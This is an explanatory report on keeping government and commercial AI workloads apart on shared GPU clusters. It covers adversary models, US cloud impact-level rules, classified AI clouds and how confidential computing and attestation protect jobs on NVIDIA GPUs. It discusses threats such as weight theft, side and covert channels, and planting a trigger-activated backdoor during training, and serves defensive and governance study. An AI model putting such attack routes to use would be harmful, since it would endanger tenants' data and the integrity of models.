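# Isolation guarantees when state and commercial AI workloads share the same clusters

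## Who shares a cluster and what isolation has to prevent

An AI cluster is a large group of computers run as one machine to train AI models or serve them to users. Many governments and companies rent space on these clusters instead of building their own, so their jobs can end up sharing a network, a server, or even a chip with strangers' jobs. These customers are called tenants. The operator is whoever administers the machines, whether a cloud company or a national laboratory. Isolation means keeping a tenant's data and work out of the reach of other tenants and, in its more demanding forms, the operator too.

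### The parts of a cluster

Most of the arithmetic happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. A server holds several GPUs, along with ordinary processors (CPUs), memory and network cards. Servers sit in racks, and cables and switches connect the racks. NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD* describes a 2026 design for clusters that customers own themselves. It groups eight-GPU servers into blocks of 72, and the tested design has up to 16 blocks, or 9,216 GPUs. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes another version whose natural unit is the whole rack, with 72 GPUs spread over 18 thin servers and joined by NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct link between GPUs.

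Interconnects carry data between processors, GPUs and servers. They include NVLink, PCIe (which connects a GPU to the CPU beside it) and the cluster network. The cluster network usually consists of several networks. *The Life of a Token* (2026), a tutorial on the communication behind language models, separates the frontend network from the backend network, which carries training traffic, and treats the backend as the main concern for speed. Shared storage holds the datasets and the checkpoints, which are saved copies of a half-trained model. A scheduler such as Slurm or Kubernetes decides which job runs on which servers. Each server also has a management controller, a small separate computer that lets the operator monitor and restart the machine. NVIDIA's design puts these controllers on a network physically closed to users. This separation matters because the controllers sit underneath everything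 a tenant runs.

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that encode what it has learned. Inference uses the finished model to answer requests. The two load a cluster very differently. In training, each GPU computes its part of a step, and all of them exchange results before starting the next. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a job at Meta can occupy more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. Compared with messages inside a rack, delays were 7 times higher between racks in the same zone and 30 times higher between buildings. Inference sends smaller messages and needs quick replies. *Shift Parallelism* (2025) describes training as stable work for which only total throughput matters, and inference as bursty, often with unpredictable traffic.

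These usage patterns affect which tenants share hardware. A large training run keeps all its GPUs busy for weeks and works best when they are close together, so splitting one of them with another tenant gains little. Its exposure comes mostly from the network, the storage and the operator. An inference service has quiet hours, and idle chips cost money, so the commercial incentive to share servers and GPUs is probably strongest there. Training and inference can also run in the same pool. NVIDIA tells cloud operators to expect demand for interchangeable machines that can serve many tenants' training and inference, on shared or dedicated servers.

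### Degrees of sharing

The simplest arrangement, called bare metal, gives a tenant the whole physical server, with none of the operator's software running underneath. More often the tenant gets a virtual machine, a software imitation of a complete computer. A program called the hypervisor creates the virtual machines on a server, divides memory and processor time among them, and stops each from reading the others. Containers, which are lighter, package a program with the files it needs but normally share the core of the operating system with one another. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation*, a guide for operators, warns that containers may provide weaker separation than a hypervisor.

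Co-tenancy, the sharing of hardware by tenants who do not trust each other, can mean anything from a common building to a common chip.

| Degree of sharing | What the tenants have in common | What keeps them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Same site | Building, power, cooling, the operator's staff | Separate servers, networks and storage |
| Same network and storage | Switches, storage systems, management servers | Network partitions, access rules, encryption |
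| Same server, separate GPUs | CPUs, main memory, links inside the server | Hypervisor, or containers |
| Same GPU | The chip itself; with some methods also its memory and cache | Turn-taking by software, or hardware partitions |

NVIDIA's guide calls sharing a server between tenants "inherently less secure" than giving it to a single tenant, and recommends one tenant per server where possible. Bare metal gives the best separation and reduces the operator's access the most, but it also costs the most, so the guide expects virtual machines to suit most needs. The 2026 SuperPOD design supports several teams within an organisation but does not currently support multi-tenancy.

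Isolation on a single GPU depends heavily on how programs share it. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) describes three methods. Under time-slicing, programs take turns. The Multi-Process Service lets them run side by side, but they share the GPU's memory and its cache (a small store of recently used data), and a fault in one program can crash another, so the paper judges it unsuitable for separate users. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides both the computing units and the memory in hardware. *PAGE404* (2026) examines a MIG set-up that it treats as the strongest separation available on its ARM-based platform. Each tenant has a MIG partition inside a container, but all the containers still use the same GPU driver.

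Rack-scale machines make sharing a network harder to distinguish from sharing a server. An operator can split a 72-GPU rack in two so that GPUs in one half cannot open NVLink connections to GPUs in the other. But according to NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management*, this does not isolate the other networks or storage. Two tenants in one rack may therefore have a hard boundary on NVLink but depend on careful configuration everywhere else.

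Tenants also share hardware one after another. NVIDIA's *Terms and Definitions* uses "concurrent multi-tenancy" only for cases where more than one tenant has access to a physical server, or is active on it, at the same time. A server that passes from one tenant to another falls outside that definition, but before the next tenant arrives, the operator still has to wipe the memory, erase the local drives and return the firmware, the low-level software built into each device, to a known good state.

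### What there is to protect

The *information security* entry in the glossary of NIST, the American standards institute, quotes US law, which divides information security into three properties. Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure". Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction. Availability means "timely and reliable access to and use of information".

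For an AI developer, the obvious breach of confidentiality is the theft of model weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) puts the training investment behind them in the billions of dollars and notes that stolen weights could enable serious harm. Encrypting weights on disk and on the network does not fully protect them, because an ordinary computer has to decrypt them to use them. Thieves may also want training techniques, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a technique can fit into a few lines of code. A leak far too slow to extract a set of weights might therefore still be useful to them.

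Integrity fails if someone alters the data, code or weights during training, for instance to plant a behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger. It also fails if the operator runs a different program from the one the tenant sent and returns false results. Either failure can be hard for the tenant to notice, because the run still finishes and produces a model.

A stopped run is a failure of availability. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) observes that a hardware fault in one GPU can send a run of several weeks back to its last checkpoint, with much computation to repeat, because the GPUs work in step. An attacker who could crash one server could presumably cause the same loss on purpose. Technology offers the least protection against this kind of attack, since encryption can't stop an operator from shutting down a machine. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for protected AI jobs, excludes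 such attacks from its guarantees on the ground that anyone who controls infrastructure such as the operating system or the hypervisor can trivially carry them out.

### Four adversaries

An attacker's options depend mostly on the access they start with, which also determines which defences are relevant. Wealth and skill matter too. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a page by the security company Irregular about a report it wrote with the research organisation RAND, counts 38 distinct ways to steal weights and grades attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states.

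Of the possible attackers, another tenant has the least access. *Cascade* (2026) gives a typical description, in which the attacker can run jobs on the same hardware as the victim but has no administrator rights and no physical access to the machine. Such a tenant looks for flaws in the hypervisor or the driver, or for a side channel. A side channel is an unintended leak, such as timing or power draw, that reveals something about a computation. For example, two jobs that use the same cache slow each other down, and the pattern of delays depends on what each of them is doing. In a covert channel, two programs cooperate, using a shared resource to pass data across a boundary that should separate them. This becomes a concern once an attacker already has a program inside the victim's job and needs to get data out.

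The operator's software and staff have far more access. A hypervisor protects tenants from each other, but it can ordinarily read everything they hold in memory, and so can an administrator who controls it. Even an honest operator may employ a dishonest administrator or suffer a break-in. NVIDIA's threat model for its protected GPUs, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reconstructs it, assumes an attacker who may control the start-up firmware and the operating system and can read or change traffic between the CPU and GPU.

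The main defence against this enemy is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that the hardware protects from the rest of the machine, including the operator's software. Confidential computing means running work inside a TEE so that data stay protected while in use. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a whole virtual machine protected in this way, and recent GPUs extend the protection to their own memory. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works for CPUs. The chip creates a fresh key each time the environment starts and uses it to encrypt everything the environment keeps in memory. The key stays in dedicated hardware, where the cloud company's software cannot read it.

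The tenant still needs a way to check that it is connected to a TEE. Attestation provides one through a signed hardware report that identifies the device and the software running on it. The manufacturer burns a secret into each chip and publishes certificates that authenticate the matching public key. As the software loads, the chip computes a fingerprint of each layer and signs the result. A remote party checks the signature, compares the fingerprints with those it expects, and only then sends its data. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes a version in which a separate key service withholds the decryption keys until the check succeeds.

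Attestation identifies the software on a machine but doesn't show that the software is safe. Trask and colleagues give the example of a protected machine with remote login left open, which could let an administrator sign in and change the code after the attestation report was sent. It also matters who does the checking. NVIDIA's guide recommends a related procedure in which the cloud's own control system checks every server as it starts. This helps the operator find tampering, but it gives no assurance to a tenant who distrusts the operator unless the tenant can check too.

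Published designs differ on whether they protect against someone with physical access who attaches equipment to the machine. *EnclaveX* includes memory probing among the attacks it should withstand, but *C8s* (2026), a design for protected clusters, does not. Its threat model assumes that the cloud company may attack through the hypervisor it runs, but will not tamper with the chips in the servers it racks and cables. This matches the market, where TEE makers have moved towards very low performance overhead even when that meant giving up resistance to physical attack, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). A claim that a service is secure "even against the operator" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it covers physical attacks by the operator's employees.

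Finally, the hardware supplier can attack without entering the data centre. A chip maker, or someone who has infiltrated its supply chain, could build a hidden circuit into a GPU. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists model corruption, planted backdoors and extraction of information among the possible results. TEEs cannot protect against a malicious supplier, because they depend on the supplier's secrets and signatures. Trask and colleagues therefore do not call the technology trustless, but claim that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break it. That claim holds only while the design has no exploitable flaw and the chip's secrets stay secret. Checking the silicon independently is hard, and a flaw hidden in a chip cannot be patched after delivery. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*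 (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey which found that no single inspection method gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

### The state in four roles

A government can be the victim, the attacker, the operator or the verifier, and sometimes more than one of these at once.

The state can be a victim when it is a tenant with secrets, such as a ministry that trains a model on classified records. In its advice for customers with highly sensitive data, France's state cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, says confidential computing can make attacks by the host or other tenants harder, but does not consider it secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. The agency advises users who face that threat to stay off shared infrastructure run by providers they cannot trust, and to use confidential computing on dedicated hardware as an extra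 layer of protection.

A state attacker can combine kinds of access that most criminals cannot. For example, it may rent servers, recruit an administrator and tamper with a hardware shipment. The leaders and experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy to deter theft or sabotage by other states as the top priority in AI security, and confidential computing fourth. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that protecting research know-how against the most capable states could take isolated facilities, intensive vetting and years of preparation. Those measures are hard to reconcile with renting part of a commercial cluster. A state may also have legal power over both the cloud company and the chip maker, and the assumption that the two will not collude would then seem much weaker.

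When the state operates the cluster, it does so through a national laboratory or a public computing centre, and a company may be its tenant. The company, rather than the state, then has to worry about the operator's administrators.

The fourth role, the verifier, comes from arms control. A verifier is an outside party that checks claims about how compute is used without trusting the operator. It might be a regulator, a treaty body or an auditor, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, or a rival government. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider rules on uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, and they want checks that work even against a state determined to cheat. The verifier has to confirm that each declared workload, meaning work that the operator or tenant has reported, matches the report and follows the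 rules. It also has to establish that there is no covert workload, meaning hidden work such as an undeclared training run. (This is different from a covert channel, which is a hidden path for data.) One approach is compute accounting, which compares a cluster's total chip-hours with the declared and checked work to see how many are unexplained.

A state that signs such an agreement would probably be both inspector and inspected, with different interests in each role. To serve both interests, Cankaya and colleagues require their monitoring device to prevent the inspected party from hiding significant amounts of information in the observed traffic, and to prevent the verifier from extracting the inspected party's proprietary information.

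Strong isolation can both hinder and help verification. An operator who cannot see into a tenant's job cannot tell a verifier what the job is, and a tenant with something to hide gets the same protection as an honest one. But an outsider could, in principle, use the signed reports that reassure tenants to learn which software a chip is running, and Baker and colleagues list confidential computing among the possible foundations for verification. It is still unsettled how far confidential computing can serve that purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* repeats an earlier assessment that verifiers could not yet use TEEs to check workloads in detail without seeing the customer's code or data, though the technology was getting closer.

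The goals of isolation and verification can therefore conflict. Can a shared cluster hide its tenants from one another and from the operator, and if so, can a verifier still learn what the machines are doing?

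## How governments place AI work on commercial infrastructure today

Governments already rent commercial machines for AI work, although the question of isolation is not settled. Their security agencies have had to decide which other customers may use the same hardware. The United States publishes its rules in some detail, at least for unclassified work and the lower levels of classified work.

### American rules on who may share hardware

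A cloud company that wants federal customers normally goes through FedRAMP, a government-wide programme that assesses a cloud service once so that many agencies can reuse the result. The White House budget office set the programme's direction in a 2024 memo, excerpted in FedRAMP's *M-24-15 Section II. Vision*. Under the memo, FedRAMP should not require or incentivize cloud companies to create separate offerings for federal use. The budget office reasons that agencies benefit when companies invest in and maintain their main products, and that other customers benefit when companies improve those products to satisfy the government. It therefore intends ordinary federal work to share infrastructure with commercial tenants.

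FedRAMP, which long graded services as Low, Moderate or High, announced new rules in *Propelling Change* (2026). Classes B, C and D now replace those three levels, according to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Class A is for companies still working towards a higher class. Even when a service is certified, each agency must still decide whether to permit a particular system to run. Providers now largely define and justify their own security methods instead of following precise instructions, according to *Time for a Change*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring. In return, FedRAMP and the agencies should receive more standardised information, but outsiders will probably learn little from the class alone about how a service keeps its tenants apart.

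The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, adds its own scale of Impact Levels. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which approves cloud services for the department, defines the levels in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). DISA distinguishes logical (or virtual) separation, where software or encryption keeps tenants apart on shared hardware, from physical separation, where tenants use different hardware.

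| Impact Level | Data | Who may share the hardware | Separation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public data and other unclassified data of low sensitivity | Anyone, including the general public | Whatever FedRAMP Moderate (now class C) requires |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which a law or policy protects | Mostly governments and the companies that support them; in some cases other companies | Strong virtual separation, with monitoring to detect attempts to cross it |
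| 5 | More sensitive controlled information; unclassified national security systems | The Defense Department and the federal government community | Logical between federal tenants; physical from everyone else |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | The Defense Department and the federal government community | As at Level 5, on dedicated infrastructure in a facility approved for classified work |

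These rules come from the January 2025 version of the guide, in which DISA marked the Level 5 rule as under review. The current version dates from June 2026. *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), an account of that version by the consultancy InfusionPoints, describes changes to staffing and facility rules and mentions none to tenant separation, but the current wording may differ.

At Level 4, DISA explicitly allows unrelated customers to share a physical machine. The cloud company must provide evidence that its controls address the risk of one customer reaching another's data, virtual network or virtual machines. The rule does not clearly exclude sharing a GPU.

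Level 5 excludes tenants from outside the federal government, and DISA gives technical and legal reasons for its caution. An attacker might exploit a flaw in the virtualization software or in the operator's management systems. Good configuration can mitigate many such threats, but the department may not accept the remaining risk. DISA also worries that a court or the police might seize another customer's data from a storage device that holds military data. Better isolation inside a GPU would not reduce this legal risk.

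Physically separated tenants can still share a building. DISA counts servers, storage, the network between them and the operator's management systems as infrastructure, but includes the building only at Level 6, so a Level 5 cluster can stand in the same hall as commercial machines. DISA also describes how a commercial data centre can hold a cloud that the department treats as "virtually on-premises". That cloud's equipment needs its own cage or room or, at a minimum, locked cabinets with closed, non-removable sides. An automated system, run by either the department or the facility's owner, must control and log entry. The owner must watch the space from outside, and DISA strongly recommends that the department run its own cameras inside.

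The guide is not entirely consistent about Level 5. A general passage allows logical separation from unclassified cloud infrastructure outside the department at Levels 2, 4 and 5, but the specific rule for Level 5 requires physical separation from tenants outside the federal government. The two agree if the general passage covers only other federal agencies, but DISA doesn't say whether it does.

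None of this protects a tenant from the operator, who administers both the dedicated and the shared machines. DISA relies heavily on encryption keys and staff vetting to reduce this risk. At every level, military customers must be able to encrypt their stored data with keys that only the department controls. This makes it harder for the cloud company's staff to read the data, and it lets the department destroy the data by deleting the keys, without the company's cooperation. But encrypting stored data does not protect it while a training job is using it.

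The June 2026 version tightens vetting. InfusionPoints reports that DISA now treats all cloud company staff with access to the systems as administrators and requires the same type of background investigation for them at Levels 4, 5 and 6. Level 6 also requires US citizenship and eligibility for classified access. Vetting lowers the chance that an administrator turns hostile but does not limit what a hostile administrator could do, which is the problem confidential computing tries to solve.

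### How cloud companies meet the Level 5 rule

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, mostly sorts its customers by region, a group of data centres that it runs as a unit. AWS has approval for Level 2 in its ordinary American regions, for Levels 4 and 5 in a government cloud called GovCloud, and for Level 6 in its Secret region. The government regions also host commercial AI models, and AWS has obtained approval at Levels 4 and 5 for Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. A commercial developer's weights therefore sit on infrastructure built for government customers, so the developer also has an interest in how well it keeps people out.

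Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) in Azure Government* compares two arrangements the company offers. Some regions serve only the Defense Department, and this restriction provides the required separation. Microsoft's other government regions also serve states, cities and tribal governments, and some services there need extra configuration to reach Level 5.

That configuration can mean renting a whole server. According to the consultancy Aprio, Level 5 virtual machines in the mixed regions must run on a physical server dedicated to one customer. Groups of virtual machines that grow and shrink with demand cannot use this option, so they need machine types large enough to fill a server alone. An older Microsoft post describes a virtual machine with NVIDIA's Tesla M60 GPU that takes up the entire host, which isolates it enough for Level 5 outside the department's own regions.

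This falls between a shared server and a separate cluster. The server is exclusive, but the network and the management systems presumably still serve cities and states, even though DISA counts both as infrastructure. *What Is Azure Government Cloud?*, an overview by the vendor Knox Systems, offers a possible explanation. It reports that DISA approved logical separation by encryption, with keys that the customer manages in special hardware. If that is correct, DISA accepts encryption in place of at least some physical separation.

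The written rule had moved in the opposite direction. InfusionPoints (2024) noted that DISA had stopped listing as acceptable isolated Level 5 work inside a cloud approved only for Level 4. Microsoft claims that its mixed regions meet Level 5 in their own right, so its position does not strictly conflict with the rule, but "physical separation" seems to allow more flexibility in practice than the phrase suggests.

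Oracle gives the Defense Department its own regions and hosts other government customers elsewhere. Inside the department's regions, it relies on virtual separation, including a network card isolated from its host server, which should prevent a compromised virtual machine from compromising the network. Customers who want more separation can rent a dedicated server. Virtual separation fits the Level 5 rule because the other customers in those regions already belong to the permitted community.

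Requiring whole servers adds little to the cost of a large training run, but a customer whose small inference service needs one GPU for part of the day would have to pay for an entire machine.

### Public machines that take commercial users

Companies also compute on machines that the state hosts. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced two such partnerships. It planned the Lux and Discovery machines with AMD at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Solstice and Equinox with NVIDIA and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory. Solstice was to have 100,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, and Equinox 10,000. An official told Reuters that, under the AMD agreement, the department would host the computers, the companies would supply them along with the capital, and both sides would share the computing power.

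The isolation in such a deal depends on how the partners divide the machine. If each has its own racks, they share little beyond the site and perhaps the storage. If they take turns on the same racks, fewer chips sit idle, but the laboratory has to clean the racks at every handover, and a mistake could expose one partner's work to the other. Isolation is more complicated if the company that supplies and maintains the hardware is also a tenant on it.

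Europe's shared machines are closer to traditional scientific computing. National computing centres host the supercomputers at the core of the European Union's AI Factories, and the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a public body of the EU and participating countries, helps to buy them. Researchers, start-ups and smaller companies can apply for time on them. The UK government funds Isambard-AI, a machine with more than 5,000 NVIDIA GPUs at the University of Bristol, and makes it available through a national allocation scheme. The British state also rents capacity. Amazon's public-sector announcements of June 2026 included national-scale AI for the United Kingdom.

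On machines of this kind, a scheduler typically assigns servers to one project after another, while all the projects share the same network and file system. A start-up may therefore run on GPUs that a university group used before it. That risk is usually acceptable for open research, but it would be much harder to justify for a ministry's confidential records or for a company whose model weights are its main asset.

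### Classified AI clouds, running and planned

AWS Secret Cloud for Industry serves defence contractors, research institutions and other organisations cleared to handle classified information. It launched on 30 June 2026, after several years of work with DISA and the agency that oversees contractors' security, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. American defence contractors have historically had to build and maintain their own facilities for classified programmes, as Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026) explains. They can now use Amazon's machines to run classified work that they own.

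Amazon holds a provisional authorization for the service at Impact Level 6 and connects each customer's secure facility over a private line. The weapons maker Northrop Grumman was the first contractor to deploy a classified workload, in a region called Secret-East. Amazon promotes the service for generative AI and high-performance computing but does not say whether Northrop Grumman's first workload involves either. The launch therefore shows that contractors can run classified work on this infrastructure, but not that anyone has trained a model there.

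Contractors use what Amazon calls "the same classified infrastructure trusted by the Department of War". AWS also lists intelligence agencies and civilian departments as customers of its Secret cloud. All of these customers share an operator and, apparently, at least a region. Amazon does not explain in its announcement whether customers can also share a server or a GPU, or how it would keep them apart if they did. Planche, in *AWS Built a Classified Cloud for Select Contractors* (2026), notes that press coverage of the launch relied on statements by executives and cited no independent audit or published accreditation document.

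DISA's rule leaves the position of contractors somewhat unclear. At Level 6, the Secret cloud, logical separation is enough between federal tenants, but tenants from outside the federal government must use separate hardware. A classified programme owned by a private company does not fit neatly into either category. At Level 5, DISA admits contractors that operate a system for the government, but mainly to fulfil the contract, not for a company's general storage. If contractors count as part of the federal community at Level 6, software alone could separate the workloads of two rival weapons makers.

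The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, announced its own AWS cloud on the same day. NNSA (2026) describes it as the first cloud environment with enterprise authorization for Secret/Restricted Data, a category that covers nuclear weapons information. The cloud connects laboratories, plants and other sites, and is giving design and production agencies access to common tools. It was not yet running AI workloads at the time of the announcement, but NNSA said it "will house" the agency's first workloads for the Genesis Mission, a national programme to apply AI to science. NNSA says the cloud maintains boundaries, but does not describe them or specify which hardware, if any, it shares with other AWS customers.

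A month later, CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to leading AI laboratories, and Leidos, a large defence contractor, announced a plan for a classified AI cloud. CoreWeave "plans to offer" its platform for training and inference inside data centres accredited as Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities, the sealed sites where agencies handle some of their most closely held intelligence (CoreWeave, 2026). The capacity would be dedicated to American government work, and the design would depend on mission needs and congressional funding. The companies did not name a site, a customer or an opening date.

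The plan puts government tenants on separate hardware from CoreWeave's commercial customers, but it uses the same technology stack as CoreWeave's most advanced commercial systems. A flaw in that software could therefore exist in both environments, even if the government copy would be much harder for an attacker to reach. Leidos would handle the security architecture and accreditation support. In *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, Constantin (2026) identifies clearance, not chip supply, as the constraint on the project.

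Agencies can also avoid other tenants altogether. In June 2026, Palantir, a data-analysis company with many government customers, launched a product for air-gapped systems, which have no connection to unsecured networks. Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, reports that agencies can run NVIDIA's open models on their own infrastructure, train them on their own data and keep the resulting weights. Mitchell names no agency that has deployed the product. This arrangement gives an outside operator the least access of those described here, but the agency still depends on Palantir's software and NVIDIA's chips, so the supplier risk remains.

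An air gap cuts a system off from the outside, but several tenants may still share the hardware inside. For example, DISA requires a Level 6 cloud to be a closed, self-contained environment, but allows many missions from different organisations within it. For those missions, the most relevant attacker may be a legitimate user of the same cloud.

### How far the rules count as evidence

The American rules depend on who the other tenants are. At Level 5, DISA accepts logical separation, meaning separation by software alone, between a military system and another federal agency's, but would not accept it between that system and a city government's. Although the hypervisor is equally strong in both cases, the department expects less hostility from a federal tenant and has more power over one that misbehaves. Its acceptance of logical separation among federal tenants is therefore weak evidence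 that such separation would stop a determined attacker.

The demand for physical separation partly reflects fear of legal seizure, and DISA presents its Level 5 policy as caution about risks that configuration can reduce but may not remove. The demand therefore does not prove that logical separation fails. Level 4 is perhaps more informative, because there the department accepts unrelated customers on the same machine as information whose disclosure could cause serious harm. It still asks for monitoring as well as barriers, which suggests that it does not expect the barriers to be perfect.

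The public rules do not cover the most sensitive work. DISA's guide covers nothing above Secret and refers such missions to other policies. Amazon reports that in 2017 it gained accreditation for every American classification level, including those above Secret. CoreWeave's planned facilities would probably also fall largely outside the guide, so an outsider cannot assume that the Level 6 rule on tenants applies there.

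The size of these systems is also not public. Neither Amazon nor NNSA gave a GPU count when announcing its cloud, and CoreWeave gave none for its plan. A verifier who wanted to include such sites in compute accounting would start without a total chip count, and governments may well exempt classified work from inspection.

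## How confidential computing protects a job on a GPU server

An administrator who controls the hypervisor can read a running job's memory despite staff vetting, dedicated servers and encrypted disks. Confidential computing largely prevents this by running the job in a confidential virtual machine (CVM) and extending the protection to a GPU that supports it.

NVIDIA first offered confidential computing on its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100, and has continued it in the later Blackwell and Rubin generations. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), requires the GPU to be paired with either an Intel CPU with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or an AMD CPU with Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). For AMD, it recommends the SEV-SNP version, which also guards memory against tampering.

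### The processor starts an encrypted virtual machine

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how AMD's version works and notes that other makers' designs differ mostly in names and firmware details. A small security processor sits on the same chip as the main CPU cores and starts before them. When the operator launches a CVM, the security processor generates the CVM's encryption key and loads it into the memory controller, which handles all data moving to and from the memory modules. The hypervisor cannot access the connection that carries the key.

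The controller encrypts data as it leaves the chip and decrypts it as it returns. The tenant's data is therefore readable inside the CPU, but the memory modules hold only its encrypted form, or ciphertext. The hypervisor still takes over from the CVM very often, for example to handle an interrupt. Each time, the hardware encrypts the values the CPU was working on, so the hypervisor cannot read those either.

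Encryption alone would not stop tampering. The hypervisor chooses which physical memory page each of the CVM's pages maps to, so it could restore an old page or substitute another without breaking the encryption. To prevent this, the hardware checks memory accesses against a protected table. If the hypervisor has moved or replaced a page, the check triggers a fault that the CVM can catch.

The security processor also takes a fingerprint of the CVM's starting software, which it can later sign and send to the tenant. The hypervisor still allocates memory, schedules the CVM and carries its traffic to disks and networks. Researchers have found flaws in both AMD's and Intel's protections. Breaking these protections exposes the GPU too, because the CVM holds the data before the GPU does and has full rights to configure the GPU.

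### The GPU boots and closes its memory

In NVIDIA's published start-up sequence for the H100, the operator switches on confidential mode and resets the GPU. The firmware clears the GPU's memory and internal state, sets up a firewall, and only then enables the PCIe link to the CPU, so the firewall is in place before the host's software can reach the GPU.

The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a paper by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, reconstructs the order of the checks. A security processor starts first, running permanent code in the chip that checks the signature on the processor's own firmware. On some boards a separate controller also checks that firmware. The security processor then checks the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which initialises the GPU and manages its resources. NVIDIA ships this firmware with its driver,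 the program an operating system uses to control the GPU. The driver passes the firmware to the GPU through unprotected memory, where a hostile host could alter it, but the altered copy would fail the signature check.

Checking firmware signatures would not help if an attacker could reinstall an old signed version with a known flaw. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, servers on Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later cannot go back to 1.7.1 or earlier, which prevents at least one such rollback.

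On an ordinary GPU, a host administrator can read and change the control registers, which hold the chip's settings, and can access the GPU's memory. In confidential mode, the firewall hides most registers and blocks the host from a protected region that takes up most of the GPU's memory. The GPU also restricts its own parts. Once a computing unit has accessed the protected region, it can no longer access memory outside that region. The copy engines, which move data in and out, must encrypt anything they carry from the protected region to unprotected memory.

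Nertney and Mandakolathur report that confidential mode also disables a hardware debugging port and the performance counters, which an attacker could use to infer what the GPU is doing. The server's management controller can then access little information about the GPU beyond the card's health.

### The two sides agree on keys

The CVM and the GPU are now protected, but the PCIe link between them is not. Before they exchange any of the tenant's data, the driver inside the CVM and the firmware inside the GPU run a Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Each side sends a public value and combines the one it receives with its own secret. Both get the same master secret, which someone who only listens on the link cannot work out.

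They derive all the keys for the session from this secret. An H100 uses 44 keys, according to the slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. The GPU's eight copy engines have 32 of them, because each engine needs separate keys for the two directions of data transfer and for two levels of software privilege. The GPU System Processor has six, and the other six belong to SEC2, a second security processor that checks commands and clears memory. The keys disappear when the operator shuts down the CVM or resets the GPU.

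### What the attestation check covers

So far the tenant has no proof that any of this happened. The operator could have supplied an ordinary GPU, an altered one, or software that imitates a GPU. In confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until someone sets a "ready" flag, and the tenant's software should set it only after the GPU passes attestation.

The check first verifies the GPU's identity through a chain of five certificates, which connects the private key burned into each GPU to NVIDIA's root certificate. Two of the certificates come from the GPU and three from the driver. The checking program replaces the driver's copy of the root certificate with its own, because a compromised driver could otherwise make a false chain appear valid. It also uses an online NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, for instance because a key leaked.

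The program then fetches the GPU's report, which contains 64 records with fingerprints of firmware and settings. The GPU signs the report with a key it derives partly from the burned-in secret and partly from its firmware measurements. NVIDIA publishes signed lists of the correct values for each driver and firmware release. The program compares the report with these lists, and a single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

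The tenant also needs the CPU's report, because a genuine GPU attached to an unprotected virtual machine would protect very little. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a remote service that checks both reports together before the CVM receives secrets such as the keys that decrypt a model. This check typically happens once, at start-up, so it does not detect whether someone later exploits a bug in the software that passed.

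A tenant who skips attestation may not notice that a GPU is in NVIDIA's developer mode, which leaves the performance counters open. NVIDIA (2025) warned in its August release notes that a GPU started in this mode already has the ready flag set, so it will run a job. If the tenant does run attestation, it detects the mode and fails.

The check depends on online services, which is awkward for the air-gapped systems some agencies prefer. NVIDIA lets such sites run it locally but concedes that their revocation data may be out of date. Operators of a classified cluster would have to import updates by hand, and until they did, a GPU that NVIDIA had already revoked could still pass the check.

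### One batch of training data, from disk to GPU and back

Suppose a ministry trains a model on confidential records, using one H100 in a rented server. The records are stored on the operator's storage system, encrypted with the ministry's own key. Disks and network cards cannot write into a CVM's private memory, so the encrypted records first go into memory that the CVM shares with the host. The CVM then copies them into its private memory and decrypts them there with the key it received after attestation.

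Next, a batch of records has to move to the GPU. The CPU also blocks the GPU from accessing private memory, so the driver encrypts the batch again, this time with a session key, and places it in another piece of shared memory called a bounce buffer. The buffer holds only ciphertext, though the host can read it. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the batch over PCIe, decrypts it and writes it into the protected region.

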